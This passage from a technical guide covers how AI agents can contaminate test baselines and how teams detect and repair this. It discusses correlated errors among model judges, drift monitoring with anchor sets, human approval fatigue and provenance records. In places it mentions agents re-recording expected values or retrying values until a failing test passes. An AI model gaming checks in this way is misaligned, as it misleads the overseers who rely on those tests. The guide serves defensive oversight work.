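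Different kinds of evidence also reveal different errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person and several AI agents through three experiments. The person noticed only 12% of one group of agents' errors in two of the experiments and 26% in the third. But the agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense, which can reveal an impossible measurement even when the log contains no errors.

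### How often models make the same mistake

A second model is the cheapest check in the table, so teams are likely to use it most. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 models shared mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

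Newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

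A common way to express the loss is the effective number of independent judges. (A judge here is a model that scores or approves another system's output.) If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. The paper counted the answer most of 100 people had chosen as correct, but those people often disagreed, so some of the judges' "errors" are defensible readings.

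Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using frontier models from different companies didn't help much, because they shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

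Combining strong models with weaker ones gave more independent evidence, but not always better decisions. On one dataset, a panel of six frontier and five smaller models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. The effective number of independent judges measures how much information the votes contain, so it can't be used alone to choose a panel.

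### What a second model can do

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 yes-or-no entries and a second model judges each one. Both are wrong 8% of the time. If their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong about the same entry is

0.08² + ρ × 0.08 × 0.92

This is 0.64% for independent errors and 4.8% for a correlation of 0.56, the average among the three frontier judges.

| Out of 1,000 entries | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
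|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors that the second model catches | 74 | 32 |
| Agent's errors that it misses | 6 | 48 |
| Correct entries that it disputes | 74 | 32 |
| Error rate among entries where both agree | 0.8% | 5.1% |

With correlated errors, half of the disputed entries are wrong, so they are worth having a person check. But agreement only lowers the chance of an error from 8% to 5.1%. A second model is therefore much more useful for choosing which entries a person should examine than for approving the rest.

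Song's experiment also suggests that a different model can find additional errors. One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. The 56.7% was also the best result among several pairs of runs, and that pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors. The worst pair found 44.7%. Song also couldn't verify the original records of the same-model reviews.

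A team can look for models that differ more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their written answers together. Texts that share more patterns take up less space when compressed together. Models with less in common by this measure also shared fewer errors on unrelated tests. After correcting for chance, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs shared some errors.

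The simplest way to test whether two models make independent errors is to have both label an anchor set, whose correct labels are known. If each model is wrong on 8% of 200 anchors, both would be wrong on about one of the same items if their errors were independent, and on nine or ten if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

Panels of models also need a rule for when to look for other evidence. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) adds a check from a different source and finds that it helps most on close votes, where one more vote can change the result. But checking only close votes would miss unanimous mistakes, which matter most for a baseline because nothing about the vote looks suspicious. To address these, *JuryProbe* (2026) tests whether the models in a panel tend to miss the same false claims. If they do, it checks the panel's risky approvals against the source material.

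### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

A model used as a judge can also change without notice. Many companies have a model score their product's answers and treat a falling average as a fall in quality. The judge often runs on another company's servers, where a new version or a rewritten scoring prompt can lower the scores while the product stays the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the judge or the product has changed.

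In Li's main setup, a cheap judge scores every answer and a stronger judge scores 30% of them. A monitor combines the scores and raises a system alarm if quality appears to fall in any topic. A separate test runs alongside the monitor, using 200 anchors that people scored from 0 to 1 before monitoring began. After every fifth answer, the stronger judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again. The anchors and the human scores stay fixed, so a lasting shift in the test results can only come from the stronger judge.

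For each anchor, the test calculates a gap:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the person agree, and a lower gap means the judge is harsher than the person. The starting gap, g₀, is the average gap over all the anchors when monitoring begins.

The test then keeps a running total of evidence that the judge has changed. The total starts at 1, and each new anchor score multiplies it by

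1 + λ × s × (g₀ − g)

Here s is +1 in a test for a harsher judge and −1 in a test for a more lenient one. The test uses only earlier anchors to set λ, which acts as the size of a bet that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap averages g₀, so the multiplier averages 1 and the total doesn't tend to grow. If the judge has become harsher, the multiplier for that direction averages more than 1, and the evidence compounds.

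Suppose the starting gap is 0.5 and a new judge scores everything 0.1 lower, which moves the gap to 0.45. If λ is 1, each anchor multiplies the total by 1.05, so the total passes 100 after 95 anchors, or about 475 answers.

For an unchanged judge, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often someone checks it. On the first dataset, Li tests five quality scores in both directions, which makes ten totals and a combined false-alarm risk of at most 10%. Ordinary statistical tests lack this protection because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Li also tried a common alternative, a z-test that compares recent gaps with the starting gap at the 5% level after every new score. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

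The last step assigns the alarm to the system or the judge. It uses a waiting period of W answers, called the guard window:

| System alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no change |
| no | yes | the judge changed |
| yes | before it, or up to W answers after it | the judge changed |
| yes | none, or more than W answers after it | the system changed |

The window is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores and may set off the system alarm first. An operator therefore has to wait for W more answers before blaming the system.

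### How well the method worked

Li ran the method on streams of 1,200 answers, using one dataset of assistant replies and another of summaries. Each stream had a change after the first 300 answers. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Another kept the same model but gave it a stricter scoring prompt.

| Result | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Version change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
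| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge, W = 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge, W = 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms from the anchor test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms from the repeated z-test | 75% | 67% |

The method never attributed the version change to the system, partly because the new version of the judge was more lenient. A more lenient judge raises scores, and the system alarm responds only when scores fall. The stricter prompt is the harder test because it lowered the scores, and it did set off system alarms.

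Detection depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 answers, the method detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs. Even with 200 anchors, detection took a median of 498 answers on the first dataset, or about ten days for a shop that handles 50 refunds a day.

With W at 50, the judges cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer: about 13% for the cheap judge, 30% for the strong judge's sample and 20% for the anchors. With W at 300, the setting that gave 110 correct attributions, they cost 68% to 71% as much. These figures exclude the cost of having people score the anchors. A cheaper setup cost 21% as much but missed most real faults in the system.

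### Errors the anchor test cannot see

The starting gap is itself a baseline, so it can be contaminated. Suppose the shop's judge misreads the refund policy as 80% from the first day and gives low scores to correct refunds of $90. The human scores are higher, so the starting gap is perhaps 0.4. The test checks only for movement away from 0.4, so it does not flag the error. If a later version of the judge reads the policy correctly, the gap rises to 0.5 and the test reports that the judge has changed. The report is correct, but an operator who responds by restoring the old version will bring the error back.

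Before monitoring begins, the shop therefore has to look for starting errors separately, by reading the anchors on which the judge and the people disagree. The average gap isn't enough, because a judge that is too harsh on some refunds and too lenient on others can still average 0.5. The test would also miss later changes that cancel out in this way. Li also notes that the test has less power when the judge changes on only one topic, because it pools the anchors from all topics.

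A real fault can also coincide with a change in the judge. In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, Li also made the product worse. The method attributed 53 of those 60 runs to the judge, and Li counts these among the 110 correct results because a changed judge can't provide reliable evidence about the product. The system may still be faulty after a "judge" verdict, so the shop should have people check a sample of recent refunds against the policy, or score them with the old judge if it is still available.

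### When to change the anchors

Freezing the anchors keeps an agent's mistakes out of them, but it also keeps out legitimate changes. If the owner raises the refund rate to 95%, anchors that people scored under the 90% policy become wrong, and a judge that applies the new policy will appear to have drifted.

People should then rescore the affected anchors using the new policy, without seeing the judge's scores. The shop also has to recalculate the starting gap, which is risky because the judge may have changed slightly since the last calculation without raising an alarm. The new starting gap would then include that change, and repeated refreshes could absorb many such changes, as a rolling baseline does. The shop should therefore keep the anchors that the policy change didn't affect and, before each refresh, compare the judge's current scores on them with its original ones.

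A reasonable rule is to change anchors only when something outside the system changes, such as the policy, the law or the product range. If the judge starts to disagree with the human scores more often, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't justify changing the scores.

### Separating the agent from the approver

Separation of duties means that no single person or program can both make a change and accept it. The agent can propose a baseline entry, but somebody else has to approve it, using credentials the agent doesn't have. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the policy, the anchors or the logs that the approver relies on.

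Requiring approval from a person or a second agent prevents an agent from re-recording an expected value just to make a failing test pass, but the approver still needs independent evidence.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval. At the shop, a developer whose release is waiting for a test to pass would be a poor choice to approve the test's new expected value. The paper also recommends moving reviewers between tasks, planting test cases and auditing past decisions. These measures still work when a tired reviewer's judgement gets worse.

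Involving several participants helps correct errors. In the X-ray experiments, 59–68% of corrections involved at least two participants in making, noticing or fixing the error. The person made only one of the fixes, so people may be more useful for noticing that a result is wrong than for fixing it.

### How well human approval works

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that requires a person to approve five actions a day and another that requires five hundred. The reviewer in the second system is likely to be clicking "approve" out of habit by the time a harmful action appears, even though that system appears to provide more oversight.

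Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment that supports this. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. At one point, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The automated check is designed to stop destructive or unsafe commands, not mistakes like saving $80 as an expected refund.

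Records of real code reviews show a similar decline in attention, though they don't show how many errors reviewers missed:

- Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From their earliest to their latest reviews, comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.
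- He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.
- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by about half since early 2024, for code with and without traceable use of AI.

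At the company in the second study, the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but only weak evidence about whether baselines are contaminated. Developers usually reverse a change because something visibly fails, and a wrong entry in the baseline prevents that failure.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes introduced a silent defect that passed all the checks. People readily noticed the faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they made only general checks or misread the evidence of a defect. An agent that saves its own wrong output as the expected result creates a silent defect.

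Better displays don't necessarily make people's checks more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. Many current approval prompts provide much less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. In another 80, users had turned on automatic approval.

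Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Some of that gap must exist because plans give people more to disagree with, but users who reject that many plans aren't approving everything by reflex. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people.

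Accepting a baseline entry is a good candidate for one of these decisions because the entry will affect many later checks. The request should state the effect and the source, for example: "Expected refund on a $100 order changes from $90 to $80. Policy section 4 says 90%." The quotation should come directly from the policy file, since an agent that misread the policy could also misquote it.

### How many entries to audit

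An audit checks a random sample of accepted entries against independent evidence. If a share p of the entries is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one wrong entry is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, this reaches 95% when n is 299. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a share r of errors, p × r replaces p:

| Share of entries that are wrong | Sample if the auditor recognises every error | Half of errors | 31% of errors |
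|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 192 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 965 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 9,663 |

The last column uses the share of rule-based errors that reviewers caught when Beck and colleagues planted mistakes in AI-suggested figures. If 1% of items were wrong, an auditor who caught that share of errors would find at least one in a sample of 299 only 60% of the time.

A team can estimate r, the share of wrong entries that reviewers catch, by planting errors. If it adds 40 wrong entries to the review queue over a month and reviewers catch 20, r is about 50%. The planted errors should resemble an agent's real mistakes, such as a plausible refund of $85, because reviewers will catch absurd values more often. The team has to remove every planted entry before it reaches the baseline.

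Finding no errors in a sample of 299 entries makes an error rate of 1% or more unlikely, but a baseline of 10,000 entries could still contain nearly 100 mistakes. A small baseline needs a somewhat smaller sample. If 10 of 1,000 entries are wrong, a sample of 258 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Agents' mistakes also tend to come in groups, which a random sample can miss. Suppose an agent derives 10,000 expected results from 40 policy rules and misreads one rule that affects 20 of them. A random sample of 299 results has only a 45% chance of including at least one of the 20. Checking one result from each rule takes 40 checks and is certain to include one. The best sample therefore includes at least one entry for each rule, type of change and agent version, plus randomly chosen entries to find errors that don't follow those groups.

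Entries that a second model disputes deserve a separate check. In the earlier example of 1,000 entries, the second model disputed 64, and half of those were wrong. But the auditor should also sample the entries on which the models agreed, since they contained the other 48 of the agent's 80 errors. When an audit finds an error, the auditor should correct that entry and look for other errors the same misreading may have caused.

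## Recording provenance and repairing a contaminated baseline

When an audit finds one wrong entry, somebody has to find the others with the same cause. The agent that saved $80 as the shop's expected refund may have saved other wrong values in the same run, and people or programs may have relied on them since. Provenance is a record of who or what produced each entry, from which inputs, and who checked it. The shop can use this record to list the suspect entries, which saves it from having to recheck the whole baseline.

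### What to record for each entry

A useful record for the $80 test would look like this:

| Field | Example | Use in a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Author | coding agent, run 512, started by the owner | lists everything else from the same run |
| Model and tool versions | the exact version of each | lists entries from other runs with the same fault |
| Inputs | the refund code, with its fingerprint | shows what the agent worked from |
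| Parent entries | none | finds entries built on a wrong one |
| Evidence checked | none | shows whether anything independent supports the value |
| Approver | the developer who merged it, and what she looked at | separates a real check from a click |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. If anyone changes a single character, the fingerprint changes.

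Fingerprints also help distinguish contaminated entries from outdated ones. Suppose each expected refund is stored with the fingerprint of the policy that supports it. If the owner raises the rate to 95%, the policy's fingerprint changes, and a program can list every entry that relies on the old policy. Those entries are outdated, but they were right when somebody accepted them. An $80 entry that relies on the unchanged 90% policy is contaminated, because it was wrong from the start.

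When several agents share a task, the record should also show where an instruction came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which one agent asks, on another agent's behalf, for a refund tool and the right to make payments of up to 5,000. The system grants neither, because the requesting agent has no payment rights to pass on. The record includes a field showing that the instruction came from a retrieved document. Without it, a reviewer would have to read three agents' transcripts to find the source.

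A field missing from a log can make a question impossible to answer later. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this in *Auditable Agents*. If a rule requires approval before some action and the log has no approval field, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. They also note that agents' logs often omit retries and approvals. Retries matter for a baseline because an agent may have tried several expected values until one made the test pass.

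### Entities, activities and agents

The most widely used model for such records is W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), from the organisation that sets standards for the web. It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing, such as a file, a policy or an expected value.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An example is the run in which the agent wrote the refund test.
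- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. In PROV, the word covers people and organisations as well as software.

Named relations connect them. Here are the main ones, applied to the shop:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| used | the test-writing run used the refund code |
| wasGeneratedBy | the expected value of $80 came out of that run |
| wasDerivedFrom | the $80 depends on the faulty rate in the code |
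| wasAssociatedWith | the coding agent carried out the run |
| actedOnBehalfOf | the coding agent was working for the owner |

An activity can use one entity and produce another without the second depending on the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, an agent may read 30 files before writing one expected value, and perhaps only two affected it. Following every "used" link is safer for a repair. This adds some unnecessary checks, but following only the recorded derivations could miss wrong entries.

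A record should also distinguish what influenced an entry from what supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, notes that a false memory can cause an agent's action even though it supports nothing. The refund code influenced the $80 figure, but only the policy could have supported it.

### Signed records

Anyone with access to an ordinary log can edit it. Software developers have dealt with this problem for years, because users need to know that a program they download really came from the published source code. Their solution is a signed record called an attestation. As SLSA's *Software attestations* explains, it has three layers:

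1. The predicate holds the details, such as the command that produced a file and the other files it depended on.
2. The statement ties those details to a particular file. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* does this with the file's fingerprint, so nobody can attach the record to a different file unnoticed.
3. The envelope adds a digital signature, which shows who made the attestation.

in-toto is a framework for checking a whole sequence of steps. According to its documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, a project owner first writes a layout that lists the steps and who may perform each one. in-toto then records the command and files involved as each person or program does its part. A layout for the shop's baseline could require an agent to propose a value, a person to compare it with the policy, and the build system to store it.

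SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades the records themselves:

| Build level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A record exists and identifies the output by its fingerprint. It may be incomplete and unsigned. |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record. The user running the build can supply only a few fields. |
| 3 | The build steps can't reach the signing key, and builds can't interfere with each other. |

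An agent that writes baseline entries is in the same position as the user running a build, so the level 2 rule matters most. The system around the agent should write the record, because an agent that misread the policy could still record that it had checked it.

Even at level 3, SLSA requires only a "best effort" at listing everything that a build depended on, so the links needed for a trace may be missing. SLSA also doesn't measure the quality of the code, so the $80 test could have a perfect level 3 record.

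### Provenance systems for agents

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C provenance model to AI agents. It adds types for tool calls, model calls, prompts and responses, and links these to the ordinary steps before and after them. Once a developer adds one line above a tool's code and sends the model calls through a wrapper, the software captures inputs, outputs and model settings while the agent works.

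The provenance model is meant for agents' work in general. The researchers illustrate it with a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several control options, another program scores them, and an agent running GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice is an input to the next, so a mistake at layer 2 can affect every later layer. A user who spots a bad choice can trace it back to the prompt, scores and sensor readings, then forward to the layers it influenced.

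The live connection to the printer's sensors wasn't finished, so the researchers used a simulation of the printer's workflow. They demonstrated five types of query but didn't measure how many links the system captured or missed. The first version also stores only an ID and a name for each agent, so a user couldn't list everything an agent produced with a faulty version of a tool.

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, describe a research assistant whose log doesn't depend on the agent's own account. The application watches each action and writes the log, and the agent has no tool that can write to it. Every link between an action and a file carries one of three labels:

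- "Observed" means that the tool named the file, or that comparing the folder before and after a command showed the change.
- "Inferred" means that a neighbouring action might have made the change instead.
- "Declared" means that only the model asserted the link. The application never upgrades these.

These labels would help in a repair because they show which links to doubt. But the log doesn't yet capture the software environment, and when the agent hands work to a helper agent, the application only reconstructs the events later. Any team copying the design should also check file permissions, since an agent that can run commands can edit any file its account can write to.

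Keeping signed records adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against rules and stores a signed record of each. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Each record contains the fingerprint of the one before, so if an old record is changed, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. Aegis records which agent made a call, but not the full chain of people and agents who asked for it.

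Most of this work aims to show what an agent did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that provenance work mostly produces static logs, while deletion and rollback also require knowing what was derived from what. *NovaFabric* (2026) tries to provide this information. Its tamper-evident records support a "blast radius" query, which lists what a bad step affected.

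### Tracing what came from a faulty run

Suppose the shop's baseline has 10,000 entries, and an audit traces a wrong one to a run in which the agent used an outdated copy of the policy. The shop can find the other suspects like this:

1. List every entry that the run produced. There are 200.
2. List every entry that used one of those as an input.
3. Repeat step 2 for the newly listed entries until no more appear. This adds 450.
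4. Check all 650 against evidence such as the current policy.

Complete records therefore reduce the recheck from 10,000 entries to 650. Some of the 650 will be right, so the shop shouldn't delete them without checking.

The saving depends on the links. If each link survives with probability 0.9, the trace finds an entry three links away with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Suppose the 450 derived entries are spread out as follows, with a single path to each:

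| Links from the faulty run's entries | Derived entries | Chance of finding each | Expected number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 90% | 25.0 |
| 2 | 150 | 81% | 28.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 73% | 13.6 |

The trace misses about 67 entries, and nothing in its results shows that they are missing. The shop should also audit a random sample of the entries the trace did not list. If all 67 are wrong, a sample of 299 has about an 88% chance of including at least one.

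A team can estimate its own survival rate by planting a chain of test entries, deriving others from them in the usual ways, and counting how many a trace finds. Wang and colleagues say that researchers have no agreed measure of how complete an agent's trace is, partly because whatever is missing was never recorded. They suggest a similar practical solution, which is to use an instrumented run where everything that happened is known.

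Replaying a step can also recover a missing link. Someone could change the suspected input from $80 to $90, regenerate the later entry and see whether it changes. This takes at least one rerun for each possible link, and more if the agent's output varies between runs, so it is only practical for important entries.

### How complete real records are

A survival rate of 0.9 is probably optimistic for many systems. Software packaging has some of the most mature provenance tools, but few packages use them. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined four large package registries and found attestations for only 2.0–6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages had no valid link to their source code. The attestations helped to identify the source but didn't contain complete instructions for rebuilding the package.

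Some projects also stop publishing records. In *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), 19 of the 188 packages that had released a stable version with provenance or an attestation later released one without it. A missing record can therefore be a lapse rather than a sign of tampering.

Records of AI models are patchy too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tried to trace 152,246 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to their training data. They could link only 39,942 of them (26%) to a named dataset, either directly or through an earlier model. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), developers said they wanted to know what a model was built from, but the documentation was too incomplete for them to find out.

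Information also gets lost when people copy and reuse things. Jewitt and colleagues tracked whether people kept copyright notices, as permissive licences require. Among models trained on datasets with a proper notice, 27.59% kept it, and among applications using models with one, only 5.75% did. A provenance record is different from a copyright notice, but if it's stored in a separate file, it can also get lost when somebody copies a value into a spreadsheet.

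The evidence on agents' work is thinner. Brueckner and colleagues compared their assistant with two commercial ones on 20 research tasks. Only their assistant's output included a record of the software environment. It did so every time, although the agent wrote the record itself. One of the other assistants used the same model, so the difference came from the surrounding software. However, the company behind Brueckner's assistant ran and scored the comparison, and it examined only the files each assistant delivered. It therefore left out the records that the competitor with the same model keeps inside its application.

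Human researchers' work is often not reproducible either. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (documents that combine code and results) whose listed software could be installed. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 reproduced the original results.

Provenance is hard to recover once it is lost. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. When the researchers removed all the agents' names, the method identified the right agent only 21.5–24.5% of the time, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. It also works only if someone sets it up before the agents write. It is better to make the baseline reject any entry without a provenance record.

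### What a genuine record can't show

A provenance record can be complete and genuine even when the entry it describes is wrong. Wang and colleagues stress that protecting a trace from tampering doesn't make the links in it correct. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that provenance can show where an agent came from and how it was built, but not why it acts as it does. An agent can also cite section 4 of the policy and still misread it. Provenance makes it easier to find the right evidence, but someone still has to compare the entry with that evidence.

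Even when an agent can't write its own record, the company that runs it could edit the log. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the systems they reviewed didn't establish any protection against this. Unprotected logs are acceptable for debugging, where a team reads its own logs, but not for an outside audit. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a stricter standard. For every action that matters, the record must show which agent acted, its inputs and outputs, and where the action came in the sequence. If anyone, including the operator, changes these details later, a check must fail and identify the altered entry.

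Full logs can also contain customers' details and passwords. The shop can reduce this risk by storing a protected document's fingerprint and a reference to the document instead of copying it into the log.

The approval field is perhaps the most misleading. If a hurried reviewer accepts the $80 test, the record will correctly show that a person approved it, and another team may then treat it as trusted data. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 31% of rule-based mistakes. If 5% of an agent's entries are wrong, and reviewers catch errors at that rate and reject no correct entries, about 3.5% of the "human-approved" entries will still be wrong. The record should therefore use separate labels for "approved" and "checked against policy section 4", and only the second should qualify an entry as trusted evidence.

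### Repairing the baseline

The following steps apply to any kind of baseline. They rest on engineering judgement, because there is little research on how well such repairs work. None of the 25 entries in Wang and colleagues' benchmark catalogue scores whether provenance helps a system repair its mistakes.

1. **Notice that correct behaviour is raising alarms.** Typical signs are several alarms right after a fix, a change that people keep reverting, or a customer complaint about something that passes every test. Look up the evidence before changing anything back.
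2. **Stop further acceptance.** Pause snapshot updates, monitors that adjust their own range, and scheduled retraining. Also pause any tool that automatically reverts drift, or it may undo the correction.
3. **Find the first bad version of the baseline.** Its record shows which run produced the error and which other entries came from that run.
4. **Restore or rebuild the affected entries.** Restoring the whole baseline from the last good version would also discard legitimate changes made since then, so restore individual entries where possible. If there was never a good version, work out the values again from the policy or other trusted evidence. Never record them again from the system's current output.
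5. **Recheck what people or programs derived from the bad entries.** Start with the entries closest to the error. If one of them is right, the entries built on it need checking only if something else wrong fed into them.
6. **Rerun the checks that passed in the meantime.** Include every check that used a bad entry after the first bad version. Also look for good changes that somebody reversed because of a false alarm, and for effects outside the software. The shop owes $10 to every customer who received $80 instead of $90.

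Old entries should stay in the record, marked as replaced, because deleting them would also remove the links to everything derived from them. In the K-Dense BYOK notebook, a correction adds a new entry, the original stays visible but struck through, and each links to the other.

### Finding the first bad version by bisection

Bisection finds the first bad version by repeatedly testing the middle of the range. Suppose the latest of 1,024 versions is bad and the version before the first was good. Testing version 512 leaves 512 candidates for the first bad version, which are versions 1 to 512 if it is bad and versions 513 to 1,024 if it is good. Each further test halves the number of candidates, so ten tests leave one, because 2^10 is 1,024. Checking the versions in order could take over a thousand tests.

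This works only if the test doesn't rely on the contaminated baseline. The shop could choose from three tests:

| Test | Versions before the agent's mistake | Versions after it | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version's own stored tests | pass | pass | finds nothing |
| Today's stored test, which expects $80 | fail | pass | appears to show that the agent fixed the refunds |
| A test from the policy, which expects $90 | pass | fail | finds the version that introduced the error |

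The second test is the most dangerous because the search finds the right version but reverses its meaning. For the third test, the shop also needs the policy that applied when each version was in use. If the owner had changed the rate during that period, a test based on today's policy could identify the wrong version as the source of the error.

Bisection also assumes that the error stayed once it appeared. If a developer restored the 90% rate and later undid that fix because of the alarms, the history goes from good to bad twice, and the search may find only the second change. The record for the version it finds should reveal this by listing the developer, not the agent, as the author.

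The test also has to be reliable. If each result is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is only 60%. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 93%, provided the mistakes are independent. Reliability matters most when a person or a model judges each version, as might happen with a set of labels.

### Models already trained on bad data

A trained model is harder to repair than a list of entries, because no single part of it corresponds to a wrong label. If the developers saved a version from before the bad data arrived, the simplest repair is to restore it, although this loses whatever the model has learned since. Developers can also retrain the model or use machine unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the influence of particular data.

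Researchers first developed unlearning mainly for privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data. The company knows exactly which items to remove, so retraining without them gives the ideal result, and unlearning aims to get close to that result with less computation. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) describes a different problem, in which some of the training data is wrong and the developers want to correct the effects of all the wrong data on the model, though they have identified only a small part of it.

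Retraining is no longer ideal in this case, as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) explains, because the wrong items that nobody has found stay in the training data. The difficulty depends on

γ = identified wrong items / all wrong items

Suppose the shop trained a model on 50,000 labelled refund requests, and an agent had wrongly labelled 1,000 of them "opened" because the customer used that word. An audit finds 200 of these, so γ is 0.2. If the shop removes the 200 and retrains, 800 wrong labels remain among 49,800, and the error rate falls only from 2.0% to 1.6%. The remaining errors all follow the same rule, so the new model will probably learn it again.

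If provenance records show that all 1,000 labels came from one run, γ rises to 1, and retraining without them removes the error completely. Confident learning, which looks for labels that a model confidently disagrees with, is less likely to help here because the model may have learned the same mistake.

Later work tries to correct a model without the original training data. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a method called CUTS, which needs only a small set of new examples with the same kind of error. The shop could write some requests about faulty goods that mention opening the box and deliberately label them "opened". The method then works as follows:

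1. Briefly train a copy of the model on these wrong examples, which strengthens the mistake.
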